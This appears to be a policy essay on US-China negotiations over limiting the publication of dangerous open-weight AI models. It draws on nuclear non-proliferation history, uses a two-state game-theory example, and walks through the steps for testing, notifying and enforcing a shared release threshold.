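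Even the stronger version would do little about misuse, because a model that writes ransomware on a criminal's orders is under human control. A human operator was also instructing the agents in the October attacks.

At a three-way summit in Shenzhen, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration on nuclear weapons, in which they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That declaration also promises little beyond talk, but all three governments endorsed the same text, whereas on AI Washington and Beijing each gave their own account.

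### Moderate regulation and the fear of a trap

Trump claimed broader agreement than Bessent did. He told Fox News on 19 November that he and Xi both favoured moderate regulation of AI for safety reasons and wanted to work together on sensible rules (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026, *Trump*, Reuters). The Chinese embassy in Washington responded that the two countries should strengthen coordination to keep AI under human control. In Reuters' account, the embassy did not use the word "moderate" or mention rules.

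The same day, in a speech to the Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A day later he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", because no third country was close (Chang, Ordoñez and Myre, *The latest from Trump's press conference*, broadcast transcript, 2026).

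These statements are consistent if Trump objects to global bodies but is willing to make a private arrangement with Xi. They are harder to reconcile with what he said in September, when he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI at all, though he may have changed his mind. He gave no details indicating whether the guardrails would apply to weapons, companies or access to models.

Beijing has been clearer about what it rejects. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to pace the development of the most advanced models. A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the idea as unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, WBJB reported. A country that is behind has reason to object, because if everyone slows down together, the leader stays ahead.

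This objection does not necessarily apply to limits on misuse. Amodei's proposal concerned how fast companies develop models, so Beijing could reject it and still want to keep finished models away from criminals.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, describes a general Chinese suspicion that limits on AI are a trap. That suspicion has some basis even when a limit is aimed only at misuse. A joint rule against publishing dangerous weights would barely affect Anthropic and OpenAI but would burden Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish theirs. A Chinese negotiator could therefore believe every American warning about hackers and still think the deal was bad for China.

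American officials give that negotiator further reasons for doubt. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its controls on chips and rented computing. Bessent praised the agreement on military decisions, but said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Cui Fan, the Beijing trade professor, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its advantage.

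An American lead can give defenders a head start, but it does not stop anyone from downloading GLM-5.3. Washington can also pursue that lead without Beijing. The treasury secretary evidently sees dangerous Chinese models as a problem, but his answer in November was to stay ahead of China, and he announced no Chinese promise to restrict such models.

### The November session and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. VOA had expected a round of talks around the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue. Xinhua's account of that meeting mentions no session between officials. Afterwards, Trump and Bessent talked about what the leaders had agreed.

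According to The Korea Times, the promised "exchange" probably referred to the leaders' meeting itself. If so, both governments met their deadline, but the one-hour meeting also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran. Officials could also have met separately without announcing it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Chinese commerce ministry announced the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November. The lack of a similar announcement about an AI session is some evidence that none took place, though officials may prefer to keep security talks quiet.

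Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for a first session was to begin discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the relationship allowed for much more than the September results. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

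Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trump's "joint guardrails" were an obvious subject, but neither government had said what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so tariffs will probably take up some of the time the leaders could spend on AI.

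## How nuclear rivals agreed to limit supply, and how China joined them

The United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear weapons against each other when they drafted a treaty to keep other countries from getting them. In 1975 they and five other governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to limit nuclear sales to countries that might build a bomb. China called the treaty a fraud in 1968, but joined it in 1992 and entered the suppliers' group in 2004. Advocates of joint limits on AI models cite this history, and some of it supports their case.

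### A treaty between enemies

Both superpowers at first helped nuclear technology spread, sharing it in the 1950s with allies including France and China. Soon afterwards they worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material into weapons. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) summarises research by the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller on this change in policy.

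By the mid-1960s, American intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build a nuclear bomb, according to *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. Washington feared that a nuclear-armed ally might draw it into a catastrophe (VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020)), while Moscow mainly feared West Germany.

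That fear held up the treaty for years. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, which Moscow saw as a way of giving West Germans access to the bomb. American officials had largely dropped the idea by 1965, but the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, still wanted the treaty to rule it out when he met Secretary of State Dean Rusk in September 1966. The University of Maryland's *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), the Soviet record of their talks, shows that Rusk insisted the United States would never give another country nuclear weapons or control over them. He added, asking Gromyko to keep it out of the official record, that the United States had its own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons. Two days later he repeated the general promise and said it settled 99% of the matter.

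The two men agreed easily about third countries. Both complained that India kept adding conditions, and Rusk warned that some states were already "in their seventh month of nuclear pregnancy".

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical draft treaties, which had no agreed text on inspections and no article on disarmament. Other countries pressed for both. Both governments, Britain and more than 50 other states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 1 July 1968.

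The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I, printed in the IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985), bars these states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers terrorists as well as governments. Articles II and III, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, bar the other members from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, require them to accept IAEA inspection, and allow every member to export nuclear material and specialised equipment only under inspection.

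Those five gave up very little. Article VI commits them to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament but sets no date or number, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing into the 1980s. The superpowers later limited some of each other's weapons through separate agreements. The treaty itself restricted third parties, and Werbach thinks China and the United States could share an interest in doing the same with AI. To those third parties, the treaty looked like a way to restrict rivals. Italian officials resented their "second-class status", and Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty.

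Scholars disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that they colluded after both learned how badly the spread of nuclear weapons could disrupt their alliances. In this account, the superpowers could coerce a few holdouts only if most countries complied willingly, so they combined a cartel with a bargain that offered the others something in return. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, whose criticism ISSF summarises, gives more weight to Soviet worry about West Germany and to the rough equality of the two arsenals. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes how the superpowers could use a mix of threats and bribes to win over other states. In none of these accounts did cooperation depend on the two governments trusting each other.

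### The London suppliers

The treaty's export rule covered materials and equipment but not technology. The Swiss professor Claude Zangger had set up a committee of exporters, which listed the goods that required inspection but also left out technology. France, a major exporter, had joined neither the treaty nor the committee, and the other exporters feared that it would undercut them.

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold India, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards were "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). A State Department paper that July warned that "even subnational groups" might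 one day threaten the United States with nuclear violence. Bessent expressed much the same worry about AI and "nonstate actors" in 2026.

Kissinger chose a small, quiet meeting of the main exporters over a large public conference. By December 1974, the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. France took longer to agree, and West Germany would not come without it. French officials did not want to be seen joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves. To persuade France, Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in confidence. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union met in London in April 1975 and finished their guidelines in November.

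These suppliers kept a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggered certain conditions. A government buying equipment to enrich uranium, for example, had to promise not to make a nuclear explosive with it, protect the plant against theft and let the IAEA inspect it. Because enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) can both produce material for a bomb, the guidelines also called for "restraint" in these sales. They encouraged suppliers to help run the plant or put it under multinational control. In sensitive cases, the supplier consulted the other members before selling.

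The guidelines had no force in international law, and each government applied them through its own export rules. The members kept the guidelines secret at first, then gave them to the IAEA to calm fears of a secret cartel. The IAEA published them in February 1978. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*, the group was originally known as the "London Club".

To reach consensus, the group settled for weaker inspection rules. Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, a condition known as full-scope safeguards, but France would accept inspection only of what a supplier had sold and the material it produced. Under the French version, a country could buy an inspected reactor and build an uninspected one next to it. The group adopted the Canadian condition more than 15 years after India's test, and only after the Gulf War had revealed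 how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had got.

### West Germany's sale to Brazil

While the suppliers were organising, West Germany was selling Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. American officials thought the safeguards too loose, and the deal was one reason they hurried to bring France into the group, and West Germany with it.

The guidelines did not stop the sale. Kissinger had promised that decisions would not be retroactive, so the United States had to raise such contracts with each seller separately. When it later lobbied the group for a lasting halt to exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, most members, including France, were receptive, but West Germany resisted because of its deal with Brazil. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary reviews this and three other American attempts to keep countries from making nuclear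 fuel, and finds little reason for optimism.

Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger about "crass business interests" that treated the spread of nuclear weapons as a problem no one could solve and so kept selling nuclear technology. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe attributes such sales to competition among suppliers of technology that brings buyers closer to a bomb.

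Domestic politics also slowed the group. In November 1976, the Americans could not propose or accept anything until President-elect Jimmy Carter took office, according to a British report on the group's meeting that month in NonPro Archive's *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023). The Carter administration then pressed for full-scope safeguards, France talked of leaving, and the group stopped meeting in 1978. It did not meet again until after the Gulf War.

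### China's change of mind

China's objection predated the NPT. In 1963 Peking Radio called the first nuclear test ban an attempt by Washington and Moscow "to bind China hand and foot", a charge the State Department rejected (Papers Past's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*). Five years later Peking Review (1968) reprinted a People's Daily commentary that called the NPT a "nuclear fraud" hatched jointly by the superpowers. *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (Zhan, 2022) recounts that Beijing presented itself as speaking for poorer countries against a nuclear monopoly.

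By then China had the bomb, which it first tested in October 1964, and the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear power. China still stayed out for another 24 years, so that privileged status was not enough to persuade it to join.

In the early 1980s, Chinese organisations also sold nuclear equipment and materials in Latin America, Africa and South Asia without inspections, and China gave Pakistan's weapons programme direct and extensive help, according to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002). Evan Medeiros, who later advised President Obama on Asia, found that by the early 2000s China's nuclear exports were few and under inspection. China had issued export regulations and trained specialists to carry them out.

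One explanation is that China's interests changed. Deng Xiaoping wanted foreign trade and technology, and from the 1980s China re-entered nuclear diplomacy as part of a wider effort to "join the world" (The Conversation's *Why China joined the nuclear weapons club*). *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, says that Beijing once considered the treaty a conspiracy but came to see it as good for world peace. China also had a more selfish reason to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because its neighbours Japan and South Korea could both have built them. But this reason did not apply to Pakistan, whose weapons threatened China's rival India.

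Reputation also mattered to China. The treaty grew from 97 members at the end of 1975 to 141 at the end of 1990 (VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020)). Once France decided to join, China would have been the only recognised nuclear power outside it. Ambassador Sha Zukang, a Chinese arms negotiator, told the Wilson Center (2016) that China changed its position because "the trend was very clear" and a big country should at least show willingness.

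Medeiros gives American pressure and inducements a large and lasting role. The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, for example, but American companies could not sell China reactors under it until 1998, after Beijing promised not to start new nuclear projects with Iran.

Medeiros's comparison of nuclear and missile exports shows the limits of American pressure. Washington pressed China hard on both. China largely complied on nuclear exports, but in 2002 it was still helping missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran. Medeiros attributes such differences partly to how far Chinese officials accepted the norm in question, whether they had the institutions to apply it, and their other foreign policy goals. American pressure probably affected when China acted and what it signed, and the commitments probably lasted best where China had its own reasons to keep them.

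### Disputes after joining

Medeiros also found that many in Beijing saw some of China's pledges as political, so keeping them depended on relations with Washington. China saw American missile defence as a threat to its security, which made it less willing to pursue arms control. American chip controls could likewise make China less willing to keep any promise about AI.

The link did not always stop cooperation. In 2000, while bilateral talks on non-proliferation were frozen, American and Chinese officials still met in Beijing to prepare for that year's NPT review conference, which produced the first agreed final document since 1985 (Medeiros (2001)).

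After China joined the suppliers' group in 2004, the main dispute was over its reactor sales to Pakistan. By then, members were not supposed to sell reactors to a country that kept some of its facilities closed to inspectors, as Pakistan did. China agreed to build two more reactors there anyway, arguing that a deal from before 2004 covered them, and Washington disagreed. In 1975, France had insisted on the same kind of exception for old contracts. The group had meanwhile made an exception for India at American urging, which weakened Washington's complaint.

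The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) criticises China for seeking sanctions relief for North Korea, shielding Iran and opposing stricter inspections as a condition of supply. It also reports the view that Washington damaged the others' trust by leaving the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and bombing Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

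### From reactors to model weights

The London group began with seven governments, and the most advanced AI models come from only two countries. That should make agreement easier. But a reactor exporter that breaks its promise helps one customer, while a developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights supplies everyone, so one breach defeats the whole restriction. Suppose seven developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping a promise not to publish such a model. The chance that all seven keep it is 0.95^7, or about 70%, which leaves about a 30% chance that the restriction fails.

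The biggest difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. The IAEA assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb. If someone takes that much from a store, an inspector can find the shortfall by weighing what is left. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting the original would not reveal the copy.

The suppliers tried to control information by putting the know-how for centrifuge plants on their list. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands. His network still had to buy parts, and in 1978–79 British officials discovered that it was trying to buy inverters, which regulate the power supply to centrifuges. The nearest equivalent to these parts for AI is processors, but an attacker who already has a model's weights needs only about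 a dozen and can rent them.

Governments also had more control over nuclear exports than they now have over AI. Private companies built many of the reactors, but they needed export licences, so a promise by the French government bound French companies. An American president has no comparable rule to stop Meta from publishing a model, though China's draft export controls would give Beijing one. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* argues that Russia overtook the United States as a reactor supplier partly because its political system shielded the industry from domestic opposition. The same kind of power could help Beijing enforce a limit on AI models, or help it promote them.

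Nuclear suppliers could meet much of the civilian demand by selling reactors and fuel while keeping enrichment, the most dangerous technology, at home. An AI developer does something similar when it sells access to a model's answers but keeps the weights. In both cases the customer depends on a foreign supplier, which is why some countries wanted their own enrichment plants and some companies want their own copy of a model. Civilian and dangerous abilities are harder to separate within a model. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, but in Moonshot's own tests the model kept about nine-tenths of its hacking ability.

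An open release is easier to detect than a secret nuclear plant. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme for years, whereas anyone can see a new model on Hugging Face. But early detection is more useful in the nuclear case, because inspectors who notice missing plutonium may still have time to prevent a bomb. By the time a foreign government has tested a published model, other people have downloaded it. If a developer secretly gave a model's weights to one state's hackers, outsiders might never find out.

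### What the precedent can support

The best argument for using the precedent is that it worked, at least in part, between governments that distrusted each other. They started with what the most reluctant supplier would accept and tightened the rules later, without having to disarm first, share a motive or write a binding law. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Some scholars cited by the National Security Archive think there would be many more without the treaty, though another, Etel Solingen, gives more weight to leaders' concern for their own political survival.

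Like France in 1975, China in 2026 is a major supplier that worries about the danger but does not want to join what looks like an American cartel. Kissinger won France over by offering a veto, confidentiality, and protection for its existing contracts. An AI agreement could offer China similar terms, and would have to exempt models already published in any case.

The best argument against the precedent is that the superpowers had little to gain by giving away bombs. Doing so made them no money, and a nuclear-armed ally was harder to control. In the release test, *B* was close to zero or negative, so each had reason to hold back whatever the other did. Chinese developers, however, gain customers and influence by publishing weights. The better comparison is therefore the sale to Brazil, where the seller had a lot to gain and the suppliers' group failed to prevent the deal.

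AI would also leave negotiators less time than nuclear technology did. The nuclear suppliers took 18 months after India's test to agree on guidelines, which was fast for diplomacy. The AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in carrying out cyberattacks. If negotiators started the day a closed model first showed a dangerous ability and also took 18 months, open models with the same ability could be available for about a year before they finished.

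## What a shared limit on dangerous models would require

Whether a country should withhold a dangerous model depends partly on what its rival does. Once either publishes such a model, the other has much less reason to keep a similar one private, because attackers already have most of what they need.

### Two suppliers

This example extends the release test to two states, using illustrative numbers. A company in each state has just finished a model, and the two models have similar abilities. A state gains 10 if its own company publishes. If only one company publishes, each state runs a 5% risk of losing *L*. If both publish, the risk rises only to 6%, because the second model adds little to what people can already download.

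If only one state publishes, it therefore gets 10 − 0.05*L* and the other gets −0.05*L*. If both publish, each gets 10 − 0.06*L*. If both withhold, each gets 0.

| Loss *L* | Both withhold | Both publish | One publishes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 each | 1 each | 2.5 for the publisher, −7.5 for the other |
| 180 | 0 each | −0.8 each | 1 for the publisher, −9 for the other |
| 300 | 0 each | −8 each | −5 for the publisher, −15 for the other |

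If the loss *L* is below about 167, both states prefer mutual release to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate. Between 167 and 200, both prefer mutual restraint, but each gains by releasing while the other withholds. If *L* is 180, for example, a state that releases alone gains 1, but if both release, each loses 0.8.

When *L* exceeds 200, a state loses more than it gains by publishing alone. A state facing a loss of 300 will withhold if it is sure the other will. If it expects the other to publish, it will publish too, because −8 is better than −15. A state will withhold whatever its rival does only when *L* exceeds 1,000, because the extra 1% risk then means an expected loss of more than 10.

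The example assumes that the governments choose once, at the same time, and know all the numbers. It also assumes that they would lose equally and that a rival's release does not change what a state gains from its own. In practice, a rival's release can make restraint easier, because a company that publishes second may attract fewer users, or harder, because a company that withholds its model may lose customers.

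### Enforcement and assurance

When the loss is 180, promises are not enough, because a government that fully believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own. The agreement has to remove that gain, which a guaranteed penalty of anything above 1 would do. The collapse of the agreement might be enough of a penalty. If the other state also stops withholding models, the state that cheated loses 0.8 on every later model, and after two such models it would have lost more than it gained. This depends on the other state noticing the breach, but an open release is public and easy to see.

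When the loss is 300, neither government wants to cheat, but each fears being the only one to hold back. Releasing its own model adds an expected loss of 15 for a government if the other withholds, but only 3 if the other publishes. If *q* is the chance that the other withholds, the expected added loss is 15*q* + 3(1 − *q*), which exceeds the gain of 10 from release once *q* passes about 58%. With a loss of 220, a government would need to be about 89% sure that the other will withhold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the general point that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. Shared test results and regular contact can help even if neither government is ever penalized, because they raise *q*.

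Which problem is larger depends on how similar the models are. If the other state's model adds a further 5%, perhaps because it helps with a different kind of attack, both states prefer mutual restraint once *L* exceeds 100. Each still gains by cheating until *L* reaches 200, so the range that needs enforcement is three times as wide. Above 200, each state withholds its model on its own and needs no assurance.

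Unequal gains are harder to deal with. Suppose China gains 20 from publication and the United States 10, and each could lose 300. China would publish even if the United States withheld, for a net gain of 5. The United States would then publish too, leaving China with a net gain of 2 and itself with a net loss of 8. China would agree to withhold for any payment above 5, and the United States would be better off making that payment as long as it was less than 8.

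The most obvious thing Washington could offer China in return for limits on its open models is more powerful chips. MacCarthy and Schonander say Washington should not even contemplate this, because they think the talks should not be a negotiation. The offer might not tempt China much either. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that China was placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy with a licence, The Straits Times reported. To make a serious offer, Washington would have to include better chips, days after tightening its controls.

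### From parallel rules to red lines

Parallel national rules would require the least of either government. Under the approach that MacCarthy and Schonander take from Sheehan, officials would compare their methods for testing models and reducing risks, and each country would adopt what it found useful. Neither would withhold a model because the other had done so. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, proposes joint records of AI incidents and joint exercises in which researchers probe models for ways to misuse them. He does not expect common laws, and points out that countries have never agreed on a single treaty for gene editing or genetically modified crops.

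This is enough for models that each state would withhold anyway. It may also provide some assurance when the expected loss is smaller, because each government would regularly learn what the other was doing. But it would not stop a state that gains by cheating.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should take up red lines and release restrictions only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. They therefore reject two more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, while Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 Geneva meeting as a warning. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted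 into trade.

Their order of steps makes sense if the problem is assurance, because confidence is what the two governments lack. The Geneva meeting only partly supports it, because better-matched delegations might have solved that problem without years of preparation. Waiting is also risky when open models trail closed ones by months. The two governments could instead set a limit early, on an ability that no published model yet has. No company would have to give up an existing product, and officials could build confidence before the limit applied to any model.

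Common tests with private results would go a step further. Each government would run the same test on its own companies' models and tell the other only whether a model had passed. Werbach thinks the two countries could cooperate on standardising assessments, partly because AI services cross borders and the work would be largely technical. A common test would ensure that "dangerous" meant the same thing in Beijing and Washington, but it would not oblige anyone to withhold a model that failed.

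Loke and Casper's proposal in The Wire China comes closer to such an obligation. They would start with a working group of technical and policy experts, advised by leading developers, that would meet regularly and could later write shared standards for high-risk open models. Red lines for both open and closed models might follow. Some groundwork exists, since a leading government-affiliated think tank in China has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, and CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper also warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

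*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers the most extensive design. It proposes that states deny terrorists and small rogue states access to advanced chips, the weights of dangerous models, and the harmful functions of publicly available models. Governments would track chips much as they track enriched uranium, and chips could report their location or switch off in an unauthorized country. The paper also suggests an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

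A ban on publishing models that could help someone engineer pathogens may be the best place to start. Few companies can earn much from that ability, so the gain from publishing it is small, and the possible loss is enormous for both countries. Controls on chips would help less, because they could slow a rogue state that wanted to train its own model but would hardly slow a gang that had downloaded one.

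Hendrycks and colleagues combine these controls with a policy of deterrence, under which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. They see the two as compatible, as they were in the Cold War. But China might hesitate to share the locations of its chips with a government that was openly preparing to disable its data centres.

### What rivals can safely share

All these designs need some joint technical work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four kinds by whether each would advance dangerous abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or create an opening for sabotage.

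Research on verification and shared protocols was found to be less risky. Verification mostly confirms claims already made, such as how much computing a company used, and a protocol records what both sides know. Both still carry some risk. A government could hide a flaw in a jointly built verification tool and later use it to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find faults.

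Shared infrastructure and evaluations are more sensitive. A test of hacking ability may draw on secret knowledge of real weaknesses. Skilled testers also know how to get the most out of a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a technique that raised performance on many tasks and that some developers have since built into their products.

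On this reasoning, Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release starts with one of the harder subjects. Officials could begin with the form of a test: how many attempts a model gets, whether testers remove its safeguards, and what they report. Each government could then run secret tasks on shared software. Bucknall and colleagues think general frameworks such as Britain's Inspect probably do not reveal sensitive details of national infrastructure.

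However, they did not compare the benefits of the four kinds of work, and the safest kind to share may not be the most useful. For example, two countries could agree on a well-designed reporting form without knowing whether each other's tests were sound.

### One model, step by step

Suppose both governments have adopted a joint standard, and a Chinese developer finishes a large model that it wants to publish.

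The standard needs a capability threshold. "As capable as an expert virologist" is ambiguous, because a model might answer an expert's examination questions without being able to help a novice finish the laboratory work, which is the ability the 2025 biology trial measured. A threshold for hacking is easier to define. The governments might say that a model meets it if, with its safeguards removed, the model completes the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in at least half its attempts.

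The number of attempts then matters a great deal. A model with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least 50 times in 100. At the $46 per run that the institute reported for GLM-5.2, 100 attempts would cost about $4,600.

This step is more likely to fail for political reasons than statistical ones. Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Negotiators might also choose a moving threshold like DeepSeek's, which would loosen whenever any company in the world ignored it.

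Next, somebody has to test the model before release. The developer has reason to test it half-heartedly, and its government may not mind, so an outside tester would help. China has a precedent in Concordia AI's evaluation of a DeepSeek model, published on 25 November, as 程 reports. However, DeepSeek had commissioned that evaluation, and Washington would probably want more independence.

If the developer falsely reports that a model passed the test and then publishes its weights, American testers can repeat the test and expose the false report. A company or government that expects to be caught has less reason to lie, though it could more easily hide a false result for a model whose weights it kept private.

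Suppose the model completes 60 of its 100 attempts. The developer must then keep the weights private, or remove the dangerous ability and test again. The two governments may lack the legal authority to enforce this. Chinese officials have promised automatic licences for open releases. The United States has no licence requirement, so Trump's signature on an agreement would give Beijing little assurance until Congress or a regulator acted.

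Beijing then notifies Washington that a Chinese company has withheld a model. Assurance depends on this step because each government can see which models the other's companies release but not which ones they withhold. Without notices, neither government could tell whether the other's companies were holding back dangerous models or had none to release.

American intelligence also learns from a notice which company to spy on, and the two governments have few channels for sending one. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the emergency mechanism for serious incidents was not yet operational in mid-November, and that officials had relied largely on direct contact between senior figures. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a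 stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, none of which covers a decision not to publish.

Finally, if the weights appear online anyway, officials need to find out whether the company published them, an employee leaked them or a thief took them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty much stricter than a limit on releases, would let a state demand an on-site inspection when it suspected a breach. An inspection might settle the question, but neither government seems at all likely to admit the other's inspectors to a leading laboratory soon.

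Whatever they find, the governments can only warn network defenders, ask websites to remove copies and punish the company. Researchers may one day be able to identify which model an attacker used, perhaps through the digital fingerprints that Werbach suggests studying.

Punishing a state is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to catch states that spend billions hiding a violation, but does not cover enforcement. If Washington is withholding its own models under the agreement, it can threaten to stop withholding them, though doing so would add some risk to both countries. It could also threaten tighter chip controls, but it already restricts chips to stay ahead of China, so Beijing may doubt that complying would lead Washington to loosen them.

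### Secrets and cyber weapons

Tests can reveal what a country's military could do. Beijing has particular reason to worry about this. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials have defended AI talks with China by arguing that they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

Governments have managed similar worries before by agreeing in advance on what inspectors could see. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which aircraft flew over other members' territory with certified sensors of a set resolution. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a facility's code and report only a verdict. They call the idea speculative, and each side would have to trust the inspecting system.

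A limit on releases needs much less than this. It covers only models that a developer proposes to publish, so it excludes military models. If a model passes, anyone can soon examine its weights. The secrets at risk are therefore those of models that fail, and a government can protect them by reporting only that the model failed.

Both states will also want to keep their own cyber weapons, and a limit on publishing models would let them. The limit might even appeal to their intelligence agencies, because publishing a model that finds software flaws will lead someone to repair flaws that those agencies are secretly using.

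A more troubling problem is that a government could give the withheld model to contractors or a friendly hacking group, from whom it might leak to criminals. The agreement would have to forbid such transfers, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons, but the other side would have almost no way to check compliance. If CrowdStrike is right about who carried out the October attacks, this is already a practical concern.

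### Theft and copying

A model that its developer withholds can still be stolen. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible for companies to secure their weights against the most capable states. The effort could take years and would drive away foreign researchers whom American companies depend on, many of them Chinese. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that can stop well-funded terrorists, as well as employees who leak weights because they believe in unrestricted access.

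A shared limit can survive theft if the thief keeps the model secret. If Chinese spies copy an American model and Beijing does not release it, the theft harms the United States in its rivalry with China but does not give criminals access to the model, as publishing it would. A government might also publish a model deliberately and blame a thief, so the agreement should hold each state responsible for any release from its territory, whatever explanation it gives. That would give both governments a reason to improve security at their own companies.

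Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, complicates a shared limit because Washington treats it as theft. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, counters that its legal status is unclear, that American companies have used similar methods on one another, and that Washington has recast a technical practice as a security threat. A capability threshold would avoid this dispute, since a model that exceeds it should stay private whether or not its developer used distillation. Trade negotiators could then handle the commercial dispute separately.

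### Developers in other countries

An agreement between China and the United States would not bind a developer in France, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. If a company there publishes a comparable model first, an American or Chinese release adds only about 1% to the risk. In the two-supplier example, each state would then publish unless it stood to lose more than 1,000, so one outside release could end an agreement that both had kept.

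For now, other countries' dependence on the two leaders limits this threat. Many developers elsewhere start from an American or Chinese open model, as Rakuten did with DeepSeek's, and a limit on the original would also limit what they could build. Those who train from scratch need large numbers of advanced chips. As chips and methods improve, though, more companies will be able to reach any fixed threshold, so an agreement between the two states would mainly give them time to bring in others.

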